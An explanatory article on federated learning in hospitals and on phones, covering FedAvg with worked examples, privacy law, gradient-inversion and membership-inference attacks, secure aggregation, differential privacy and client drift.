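# Distributionally robust federated learning across hospitals and mobile devices

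## How federated learning works in hospitals and on phones

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves, such as hospitals with patient records or phones with the messages their owners have typed. Each holder trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A coordinating computer combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it back to the holders. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and, with phones in mind, wrote the algorithm that later work still uses as its baseline.

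Hospitals adopted federated learning because laws and contracts often stop them from pooling patient records. The realistic alternative is then for each hospital to train a model alone, and that model is usually worse. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 160 articles in which federated and similar models were more accurate than locally trained ones in 83% of comparisons. Models trained on pooled data beat the federated and similar ones in 78% of comparisons on measures of that kind, but the median gap was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points where both approaches were good enough for clinical use.

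Those are averages, and a shared model with a good average can still perform poorly at one of the hospitals that helped train it when their data differ. Distributionally robust federated learning is a family of methods that train the shared model to minimize the loss on whichever hospital, phone or group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss.

### One round, with three hospitals

Each data holder that takes part in training is called a client, and the coordinator is called the server. In each round, the server sends out the model, the clients train it locally and send back their changes, called updates, and the server combines the results. The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues is called FedAvg, short for federated averaging.

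Suppose three hospitals want to predict how many days a patient will stay, using a model with a single parameter w that serves as the prediction for every patient. Hospital A has 8,000 records and an average stay of 2 days. Hospital B has 1,500 records and an average of 3 days. Hospital C, which takes long-stay patients, has 500 records and an average of 8 days. The loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction, is half the squared error.

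The server sends each hospital the current model, say w = 4. Each hospital then runs gradient descent on its own records, repeatedly moving w in the direction that lowers its loss. With a step size of 0.5, each step here halves the distance between w and that hospital's average stay. After two steps, each hospital returns its update, and the server averages the three updates, weighting each by the hospital's share of the 10,000 records.

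| Hospital | Share of records | Own average stay | w after two local steps | Update | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2 | 2.50 | −1.50 | −1.2000 |
| B | 0.15 | 3 | 3.25 | −0.75 | −0.1125 |
| C | 0.05 | 8 | 7.00 | +3.00 | +0.1500 |

The last column adds to −1.1625, so the new shared model is w = 2.84, and the next round starts from there. Hospital C sent by far the largest update and shifted the model by 0.15 of a day. A second round brings w to 2.55, and it settles at 2.45 after further rounds. A real neural network has millions of parameters, and the server does the same arithmetic on each one.

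Hospitals take several training steps before they report back so that they exchange the model less often. If every client took one step on all its data, the weighted average would be exactly the step that a central computer would take on the pooled records. McMahan and colleagues call this variant FedSGD. It is safe but slow, because each small step requires a full exchange of the model. They expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less and computing on the phone to take almost no time by comparison, so they had each client do more computing between exchanges. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

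However, when clients take several steps before averaging, the average of their models may differ from the model that pooled training would have found. Researchers call this client drift. The three hospitals avoid it only because their loss curves have the same shape and each took two steps. In ordinary FedAvg, each client makes a set number of passes over its data in small batches, so clients with more records take more steps. With one pass and batches of 50, Hospital A would take 160 steps and Hospital C would take 10.

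The broadcast at the start of each round matters because it gives every client the same starting parameters. Averaging two neural networks that started from different parameters can produce a bad model, since their internal arrangements may differ. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

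### What the average counts

FedAvg works towards a stated goal, which practitioners call the objective. Number the clients from 1 to K. Let n_i be the number of records that client i holds, n the total over all clients, and f_i(w) the average loss of the model with parameters w on client i. The standard objective is to find the w that makes this sum as small as possible:

f(w) = (n_1/n) f_1(w) + (n_2/n) f_2(w) + … + (n_K/n) f_K(w)

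The three hospitals have weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so Hospital C, the smallest, has little influence on the final model. The model predicts a stay of 2.45 days, which misses Hospital A's average by 0.45 of a day, Hospital B's by 0.55 and Hospital C's by 5.55. Excluding the variation in stays within each hospital, which no single prediction could remove, the losses are 0.10, 0.15 and 15.40, and their weighted average is 0.87. An engineer who saw only that average would not know how poorly the model fits Hospital C.

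There is a decent case for these weights, since they count every record once and so treat patients equally wherever they went. Giving the three hospitals equal weight would make a patient at C count sixteen times as much as a patient at A. The model would then settle at 4.33 days, which is 2.33 days too long for A, the hospital with 80% of the patients. The case for weighting by records is weaker when the records are a poor guide to who will use the model. If a dozen more long-stay hospitals adopt it next year, C's 5% weight will reflect only which hospitals happened to join the training and how many records they had.

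A distribution describes which cases occur and how often, and each hospital has its own. The expected loss is the average loss over all the cases a distribution would produce, including future patients. A hospital can only estimate it from the records it holds. That estimate is f_i(w), and it is rougher with 500 records than with 8,000. A mixture combines the hospitals' distributions by picking a hospital at random with fixed probabilities, then drawing a patient from that hospital. These probabilities are the mixture weights λ, which are never negative and sum to 1.

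In these terms, FedAvg minimises the expected loss for the mixture λ = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Any other λ is equally valid mathematically and describes a different population of patients.

### Hospitals and phones compared

Federated learning is called cross-silo when it involves a few organisations and cross-device when it involves very many personal devices. The standard comparison of the two is in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) makes much the same distinction and adds that a phone may hold less data than an organisation and has stricter limits on computing and communication.

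| | Cross-silo (hospitals) | Cross-device (phones) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Data per client | Often a whole institution's records | What one person has typed, said or photographed |
| Availability | Almost always | A fraction at any one time, varying with the hour |
| Identity | The server knows each client by name | The server uses no client identifiers |
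| What the server can ask | The same client back every round, with its earlier state kept | Probably one round per client, with nothing kept |
| Dropout | Rare enough to plan around | 5% or more of the clients in a round |

The rows on identity and on what the server can request matter most for worst-group training. A server that knows its hospitals by name can record Hospital C's loss after each round and raise C's weight in the next. This isn't possible when the server sees each phone only once, anonymously, and separate weights for a hundred million phones would be useless anyway.

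Avent and colleagues also give order-of-magnitude figures for a typical phone project. The server picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from a population of a million or more. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and between 100,000 and 10 million devices contribute. Many of the people who have the model on their phones had no part in training it.

The phones that take part also don't represent all the others. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to join only when charged, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and they pointed out that speakers of American and British English will probably plug in at different times. They set this problem aside in their experiments. Weighting phones by n_i/n also favours heavy users, so someone who types ten times as much as a neighbour gets ten times the weight.

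Hospital rounds are slower and require more human involvement. On FLIP, the platform that Garcia-Dias and colleagues built, a committee at each site decides whether to join each project, and a site receives only the jobs it has approved. Each hospital's computers fetch approved tasks from the central hub, so the hospital doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes a typical project in which Clemens Grassberger wants to predict which bone metastases need early radiation. He chooses a model using Fred Hutch's data and sends it to the other centres, which each train it on about 70% of their own de-identified records. The centres return their results for merging and later test the updated model on the 30% of records not used for training.

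Raw records stay on the client in both settings, but the updates that clients send can still leak information about those records. Two common defences are secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, and differential privacy, which uses clipping and random noise to limit how much one person or client can change the result.

### How much real use there is

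Most published studies of federated learning in healthcare don't involve a real network of hospitals. Researchers usually simulate one, often by splitting a single dataset. In *Federated learning in healthcare*, Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026) reviewed PubMed papers from 2016 onward and found 25 real deployments among 772 studies, or 3.2%. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite another review that found 10 among 107, and an earlier review put the share at 5.2%. Reviewers define "deployment" differently, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but all three are below 10%. Pitsik and colleagues attribute the low share to infrastructure and organisation more than algorithms. They report that real deployments generally performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data.

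Deployed systems can connect many more hospitals than have taken part in training. RACOON, a German radiology network, had its software at 38 university hospitals, but Garcia-Dias and colleagues found that its published federated training ran at six of them, on 582 CT scans. CODA, in Québec, covers more than a million patients but has demonstrated federated learning only in simulation. FLIP's own run joined one site in Britain and one in Thailand, and used synthetic chest X-rays. The big exception is FeTS, a brain-tumour project that trained across 71 sites on 6,314 cases.

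Several networks have started using real health records since 2025. The Cancer AI Alliance opened its platform in October 2025 with four American centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins). Dana-Farber said the platform had data from over a million patients, and in March 2026 the centres were testing it in eight pilot projects. In Europe, DataTools4Heart began testing its cardiology platform on clinical data at seven hospitals, from Sweden to Romania, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (September 2026). The US National Cancer Institute ran connection tests with three cancer centres in 2025, and NCI (2026) lists four centres it now funds for federated work. In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026) trained a blood-test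 model across Amsterdam's university hospital and the English blood service. Canada's national platform was still in development in October 2026, according to DHDP's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*.

Federated learning was used on phones before it was used in hospitals, and at a scale no hospital network approaches. In 2019, Avent and colleagues reported that Google used it extensively in its Gboard keyboard, and also for features of Pixel phones and Android Messages. Apple was using it in iOS 13 for its QuickType keyboard and for the classifier that recognises a voice saying "Hey Siri".

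It is harder to find out how evenly any of these models serves its users. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, lists "unexpected imbalances in model accuracy" as a risk of federated learning. Researchers seldom report checking for them, at least in cardiology. None of the 22 studies covered by *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a 2026 review, explicitly reported a formal analysis of subgroups or fairness. Nine of those studies used real data from several sites.

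## What privacy federated learning gives, and what updates still reveal

Keeping raw records on the client protects privacy less than many descriptions of federated learning imply, because a server can sometimes reconstruct records from the updates they produced.

### Why the records stay where they are

Privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 US health-insurance law, let a hospital share identifiable records for treatment and billing. To share records for research, the hospital generally needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Otherwise it has to de-identify the records, either by deleting 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names and nearly all dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Under a signed agreement, it can also share a version that keeps the dates.

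The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research. National laws fill in some of the detail, so a project with hospitals in five countries may have to satisfy five versions of the research exemption.

The EU is also building a common route to health records through its European Health Data Space regulation, which came into force on 26 March 2025. Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* gives 26 March 2027 as the general date of application. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the rules on reusing records for research start to apply to most kinds of data in March 2029, and to the rest, such as genomic data, in March 2031. Researchers will need a permit, will have to work inside a secure computing environment and won't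 be able to download personal data from it. The regulation doesn't require federated learning but is compatible with it, since the model can go into each environment and an update can come out, provided the update isn't personal data.

Hospitals also have their own reasons to use federated learning, and Boutros lists cost alongside privacy and regulation. With no central store of records, a single break-in is very unlikely to expose every patient, as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) notes in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI and federated learning* that a patient who withdraws consent affects only the local site. This seems to understate the effect, because the shared model has already learned from that patient's record and every other site has a copy of the model.

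On phones, the motive for federated learning is mostly trust. A keyboard handles passwords, private messages and searches about symptoms. Few people would knowingly let a company collect all that, and a company that collected it would have to protect it from theft and answer court orders for it.

### Whether an update is personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers updates and trained models depends on whether they are anonymous. European regulators don't accept as a general rule that they are. AEPD advises analysing each case rather than assuming anonymity, though it also expects that reconstructing training data will be difficult and will work for only a fraction of the data. Some projects simply assert that updates are anonymous. CVDLINK's *Linking health data with trust* (2026), from an EU-funded heart-disease project, says that model updates "carry no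 personal information".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and also very unlikely that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, quotes the board's view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The opinion leaves a large gap for hospitals because it doesn't cover the special categories of data that include health records (Velli, 2024).

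The EDPB has since gone further in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, depending on what each could reasonably do with it. An update might be anonymous for another hospital but personal data for a server operator who knows the model and can run an attack. If the operator only follows the hospitals' instructions, the update would instead be judged from the hospitals' position.

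The draft also rejects the idea that aggregated data is necessarily anonymous. In its example, a company publishes its total pay for six engineers, €550,000. Anyone who also learns that five of them earn €480,000 in total can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A dataset is not anonymous if even one person in it remains identifiable, and the EDPB warns that outliers are the most likely to be exposed. The legal position may still change. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the board opposed a proposal, part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package, to change the GDPR's definition of personal data.

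Two Swedish healthcare providers ran a pilot that used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project ended because Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the case. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, who wrote it, think such fears are often exaggerated. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated-learning company. They also report that Swedish officials have since become more open to the technology.

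### Getting records back out of an update

The one-parameter model of hospital stays shows how reconstruction works. The server sent out w = 4 and Hospital C returned an update of +3. The server knows that two training steps cover three quarters of the distance to C's average stay, so the full distance is 4 and the average is 8 days. This reveals only an average over 500 patients. But suppose C adds one patient before the next round and the server works out a new average of 8.0998. The server also has the record counts, which it uses as weights, so it can calculate that the new patient stayed 501 × 8.0998 − 500 × 8 ≈ 58 days.

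Neural networks have many more parameters, so their updates contain more numbers that an attacker can use. Take a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it receives every input. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If only one patient in the batch makes a neuron's output non-zero, the update for that neuron's weights is the patient's data multiplied by some number c, and the update for its bias is c. For a patient with an age of 70 and a blood value of 1.4, and with c = 0.02, the server receives 1.4 and 0.028 for the weights and 0.02 for the bias. Dividing the first two by the third gives back the age and the blood value.

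When several patients activate the same neuron, the division gives a useless blend of their records, which used to limit the method. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got around this limit by subtracting each recovered record's contribution from the update. This leaves another neuron with only one record behind it, which the server can then recover and subtract in turn. The server can check each candidate record without seeing the real data by computing what it would have contributed and comparing that with the update. The same check gives the record's label, which in a hospital might be the diagnosis.

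The other common approach starts from an image of random noise. The attacker computes the update that this image would have produced and adjusts the image until its update matches the real one. Valadi and colleagues tested this with an honest server, which follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. A dishonest server can also alter the model before sending it out so that the updates leak more. Every row in the table below concerns an update from a single training step.

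| Test | Server | Data behind the update | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Honest | 1 photo, five modern image classifiers | Coarse structure from one model, faint colour or noise from the others |
| Valadi and colleagues | Honest | 2 photos, the model that had leaked | Almost pure noise |
| Valadi and colleagues | Honest | 16 small images, two layouts of the older ResNet-18 | Recognisable content from one layout, nothing meaningful from the other |
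| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Honest | Up to 128 photos, two-layer network | 94–100% of the photos, exactly |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Dishonest | Several hundred records, two-layer network | Over 90% on many of the datasets |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Dishonest, with similar data of its own | Up to 512 records from phone motion sensors | All of them |

The two teams attacked different networks, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. The division trick needs a fully connected first layer, which the modern image classifiers don't have. Networks for tabular data, such as blood tests, often do have one, and the Swedish pilot used tabular data. Valadi and colleagues don't claim that their reassuring results apply to tabular data. They also warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones that leaked.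 They tried only one target image per setting. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi ran their honest-server attack on a network with random starting weights, so their figures don't show how much a network leaks late in training.

Search attacks usually work only on batches of fewer than 64 records when the server is honest, according to *ARES* (2026), which presents a dishonest-server attack that handles larger batches without changing the network's design. *No More Guessing* (2026) reports that methods exploiting the algebraic structure of updates had already handled batches of 200 records with an honest server, provided the batch was smaller than the number of input values per record.

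Several local steps make attacks harder because the server no longer receives the result of a single calculation, but an attacker can still simulate those steps. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on image models whose clients trained for one or two passes over their data, in batches of 4 or 8. Simulating several steps consistently produced better reconstructed images than simulating one, by 2.3 to 2.8 decibels on a standard measure of image fidelity for one of the attacks. Hospital A's 160 steps on batches of 50 would be a much harder target, and I would not infer from such tiny training runs whether an attack on it would succeed.

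Updates can also leak text, which matters for keyboards. *TIGER* (2026), a method for reconstructing text from language-model updates, assumes an honest server. A dishonest server could extract much more, but clients might catch it by auditing the model. Hospitals could plausibly do that audit, but phone owners would depend on their software to do it.

Attackers tend to recover unusual records first. The chain of recoveries starts from neurons that very few records activate, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that the photos activating such neurons looked unusual for the batch. A patient with a rare condition is therefore more exposed than a typical one, and may well belong to the group that worst-group training is meant to help.

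### Finding out who took part

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for example if the model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic.

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, works because models usually fit the examples they trained on better than similar examples they haven't seen. If the model's loss on Mr Smith's record is 0.02, while comparable models trained without him have losses between 0.3 and 0.5 on it, his record was probably in the training data. The server can also compute the update that his record alone would produce, then check each round whether one hospital's updates lean in that direction. Unlike reconstruction, the loss comparison can also work on the finished model, so anyone who receives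 the model can try it.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so clients can hide the individual ones. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the sum.

For the weighted updates from the first round of the hospital example, suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2.3, and B and C on 7.1.

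| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2000 | +5 +2.3 | 6.1000 |
| B | −0.1125 | −5 +7.1 | 1.9875 |
| C | +0.1500 | −2.3 −7.1 | −9.2500 |

The three numbers in the last column add to −1.1625, the sum of the real updates, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked update looks completely random. They also have to handle phones that drop out halfway and leave masks uncancelled. Typically, each client splits the secret behind its masks among the other clients beforehand, and enough of them together can help the server remove the uncancelled masks.

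Secure aggregation hides each update from the server and the other clients, but it doesn't hide the sum or the finished model from anyone who receives them. With only three hospitals, two could pool their updates and subtract them from the sum to get the third's. A dishonest server could do the same by filling a round with fake clients. Membership inference still works on the sum, so developers usually combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, tells organisations to add other protections wherever they find that updates could expose people.

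### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's data can change the result. Take a training procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data are missing from one of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the person as without, and with ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually set well below one divided by the number of participants. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular person took part can end up at most 73% sure if ε = 1, but 99% sure if ε = 5. DP thus limits how much one person's data can change the results, and the EDPB draft suggests a similar comparison, between results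 from a dataset with and without one John Smith, to decide whether an inference really depends on his data.

Two steps produce the guarantee. Clipping shrinks any contribution larger than a chosen bound, which limits each participant's effect. Random noise added to the sum then hides the effect that remains. If the bound is 1, the hospitals' updates of −1.50, −0.75 and +3.00 become −1.00, −0.75 and +1.00, so clipping changes the most unusual hospital's update the most. With each hospital counted equally, the average of the clipped updates is −0.25. If the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.33, which is larger than the average itself. With 5,000 phones in the round, the same noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0002 in the average, which is small enough for training to continue.

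Phone projects and hospital projects usually protect different things. On phones, differential privacy normally covers the whole client. The result would be nearly the same if any one person's phone, with everything typed on it, had never taken part. In a network of five hospitals, hiding one hospital's participation would take too much noise for the model to stay accurate, and hospitals rarely need to hide that they took part. Each hospital instead clips the effect of each record during local training and adds noise, which protects one record at a time. A patient with twenty records gets less protection than one with a single record, unless the hospital groups records by patient.

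Privacy loss accumulates over the rounds. It is easy to track with a quantity called ρ, from a variant of DP known as zero-concentrated DP. Each noisy sum a client contributes to adds 1/(2σ²) to that client's ρ, where σ is the noise's standard deviation divided by the clipping bound. A phone that takes part in 100 rounds with σ = 10 has a total ρ of 0.5. The standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), then gives an ε of about 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

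Who adds the noise also matters. If the server does, the finished model is protected but the server still sees the raw updates. If every client adds enough noise to protect itself alone, the server learns little, but the combined noise can ruin the model. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) uses a compromise when the server estimates which clients have the highest losses. Each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the total. With n clients, each adds √n times less noise than it would need to protect itself alone, so a hundred clients each add a tenth as much. As long as most clients add their share, the server sees only totals with enough noise in them.

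### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. Before sending an update, a client checks a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program running there. The client then encrypts the update so that only that program can decrypt it. Encryption in transit alone would stop eavesdroppers but let the server's operator read every update.

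Trusted hardware hides the updates from the company that runs the server and makes it much harder for that company to tamper with training unnoticed. Clients have to trust the chip maker instead, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The finished model reveals as much as it would without trusted hardware, unless the program running inside the hardware also adds noise.

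### Privacy levels in practice

The best-documented figures come from Google's Gboard keyboard. In 2022 Google announced a next-word model for Spanish with a guarantee of ρ = 0.81 for each device, equivalent to ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By 2023 it had launched more than twenty Gboard language models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, two of them also trained with secure aggregation. Under the standard conversion, that range corresponds to ε of roughly 4.5 to 16 at the same δ.

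Those guarantees are formally weak. An ε of 8.9 allows a result to be about 7,300 times as likely with a person's data as without it. However, the definition assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and real attackers know far less. The guarantee also covers everything a phone contributes throughout training.

Hospital studies report privacy figures that look similar to Gboard's but measure a different guarantee. Kaissis and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, trained a model to recognise pneumonia in children's chest X-rays with ε = 6 at δ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. This guarantee protects individual records, so it can't be compared directly with Gboard's, which protects a whole phone. The δ is also about two million times larger than Gboard's. It is roughly one divided by the number of training images, which is about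 the loosest value that people normally accept.

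## How clients' data differ, and what averaging does with the differences

Hospitals and phones would send conflicting updates even without clipping or noise, because their data differ. These differences, called heterogeneity, can make training settle on a model that isn't the best on average, a problem known as client drift. Even the model that is best on average can be poor for some clients, and most methods for heterogeneous data don't address that problem.

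### Ways in which clients differ

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, sorts differences between clients' data by whether they affect the inputs (a scan, or the words typed so far), the outcomes the model predicts, or the relation between the two. Clients also differ in how much data they hold and how often they can train.

| What differs | Between hospitals | Between phones |
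|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One scanner produces brighter images than another | Owners use different vocabularies |
| Outcome rates | Iron deficiency in 2.8% of one site's records and 19.5% of another's | An emoji is popular in one age group and rare in the rest |
| Relation of input to outcome | The same blood count leads to different recorded diagnoses | The same phrase leads to different next words |
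| Amount of data | 8,000 records against 500 | One owner types ten times as much as another |
| Availability for training | One hospital has the staff and approvals to join, another doesn't | One phone charges on wi-fi every night, another seldom does |

Differences in inputs are the mildest in principle, since the right answer for a given input is the same everywhere. For example, hospitals may treat much the same cancers but produce images with different intensity and contrast (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *FedBN*). A flexible enough model can learn the right answers for all of them. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) tested this by predicting who smoked among 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people. Giving more weight to the training records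 that resembled the older group helped a simple linear model but hurt a flexible one, which already fitted both groups and only became noisier. Worst-group training also changes the weights, so it probably helps more when the model is too simple to fit every client.

The same input can imply a different risk at sites with different outcome rates. In data from Zhang and colleagues, iron deficiency was less common among Amsterdam hospital patients than among English blood donors. Suppose a certain blood-count pattern is ten times as common in people with iron deficiency as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a person with that pattern has a 22% chance of being deficient in the Amsterdam data and a 71% chance among the donors. The pattern still ranks people in the same order at both sites, so one model can work for both if each site adjusts the probabilities, or the cut-off for acting on them,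 to its own rate.

That repair fails when the relation between input and outcome itself changes. Zhang and colleagues labelled a person as iron-deficient if ferritin, a protein that reflects iron stores, was below 15 µg/L. Inflammation raises ferritin whatever the person's iron stores, and the hospital patients had more inflammation than the donors. A patient could therefore be labelled "not deficient" when a donor with equally depleted iron would be labelled "deficient". Clinicians often use a cut-off of 30 µg/L to allow for this, and if some hospitals in a network used 15 and others 30, people with ferritin between the two would be labelled differently depending on the hospital. Treatment policy can also change the relation. If one hospital sends high-risk patients to intensive care early and another waits, patients with the same readings on admission will die at different rates.

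Scanners can change the relation too. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, the brightness of a tumour on a CT scan depends on both its volume and the dose of contrast agent, a dye that makes tissue show up. If, for simplicity, brightness = volume + dose, then a brightness of 10 means a volume of 8 at a hospital that uses a dose of 2, and a volume of 5 at one that uses a dose of 5.

Differences in the amount of data seem harmless when nothing else differs. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) cites two earlier benchmarks in which these differences did not hurt performance, probably because every client's data still came from the same distribution. The amount matters when a client has little data and that data is unusual, as with Hospital C.

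Real clients usually differ in several of these ways at once. Kairouz and colleagues noted in 2019 that most experiments with artificial splits divided a single dataset by label, which varied only the outcome rates. Results from such splits are weak evidence about hospitals with different scanners or labelling rules.

### Client drift with two clients

Take two clients with equal weight and a model with one parameter w. Their losses are

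f₁(w) = ½w² and f₂(w) = 4.5(w − 10)²

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 10, but client 2's loss rises nine times as steeply around its minimum. This would happen, for example, if the model multiplied an input by w and the input was three times as large at client 2, perhaps because client 2 used a different measuring device.

The average loss is ½f₁ + ½f₂. Its slope, ½w + 4.5(w − 10), is zero at w = 9, so that is the best shared model on average, with a loss of 22.5. If each client trains to its own optimum, the clients return 0 and 10, the server averages them to 5, and the average loss is 62.5. More rounds don't help, because the clients return 0 and 10 every time.

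The three hospitals in the length-of-stay example had equally steep loss curves, so averaging their best values gave the value that minimized their average loss. When the curves differ in steepness, local training loses that information. Client 2's loss rises steeply away from 10 and client 1's rises only gently away from 0, but a client that trains to completion sends back only its final value.

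In practice clients stop after a set number of steps. With a step size s, each step leaves a fraction 1 − s of client 1's distance from its optimum and a fraction 1 − 9s of client 2's. After e steps the fractions are a = (1 − s)^e and b = (1 − 9s)^e, and the shared model settles at

w = 10(1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

The table uses s = 0.1.

| Local steps per round | Where w settles | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average loss |
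|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 25.2 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 18.3 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 14.2 | 98.4 | 56.3 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 62.5 |

Client 2 nearly reaches its optimum in one step and barely moves after that, while client 1 keeps moving towards 0. Smaller steps reduce the drift. With s = 0.01, training with five local steps per round settles at 8.85, but each round covers only 21% of the remaining distance, compared with 70% with s = 0.1.

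Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that FedAvg with more than one local step generally settles somewhere other than the optimum, even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. The exception is when all the clients share the same optimum. Pathak and Wainwright consider this case unrealistic and add that there would then be little point in training together.

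The bias can still be small when nearly the same parameters suit every client. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) reports simulations in which one true set of parameters generated all the data. FedAvg with five or ten local steps missed the optimum of the training loss but came almost as close to the true parameters as ordinary gradient descent on all the data. Something similar may happen in a hospital network with one labelling rule and different scanners.

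Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, measured how much drift slows training. They divided EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, among 100 clients, a fifth of which trained in each round. In one version they sorted the characters by label first, so clients held very different characters, and in the other they shuffled them. The table shows how many rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy with FedAvg and with their own method, SCAFFOLD.

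| Passes over local data per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, shuffled | SCAFFOLD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 83 | 60 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | Over 1,000 | 266 | 4 | 4 |

With extra local training, FedAvg needed far fewer rounds when clients' data were similar and many more when they were not. On the sorted data, taking a single step on all the local data in each round required 317 rounds, fewer than FedAvg with five or more local passes. With a small neural network, FedAvg did better than single steps, reaching 78.7% accuracy after 1,000 rounds on sorted data, compared with 76.6% for single steps and 80.1% for SCAFFOLD.

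### What FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedBN change

FedProx restrains each client. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, kept the structure of a FedAvg round, but each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from w_t, the model it received from the server:

f_i(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

A larger μ keeps clients closer to the shared model, and μ = 0 gives the FedAvg objective. FedProx also lets slow devices return whatever training they have finished, whereas FedAvg systems commonly drop those devices.

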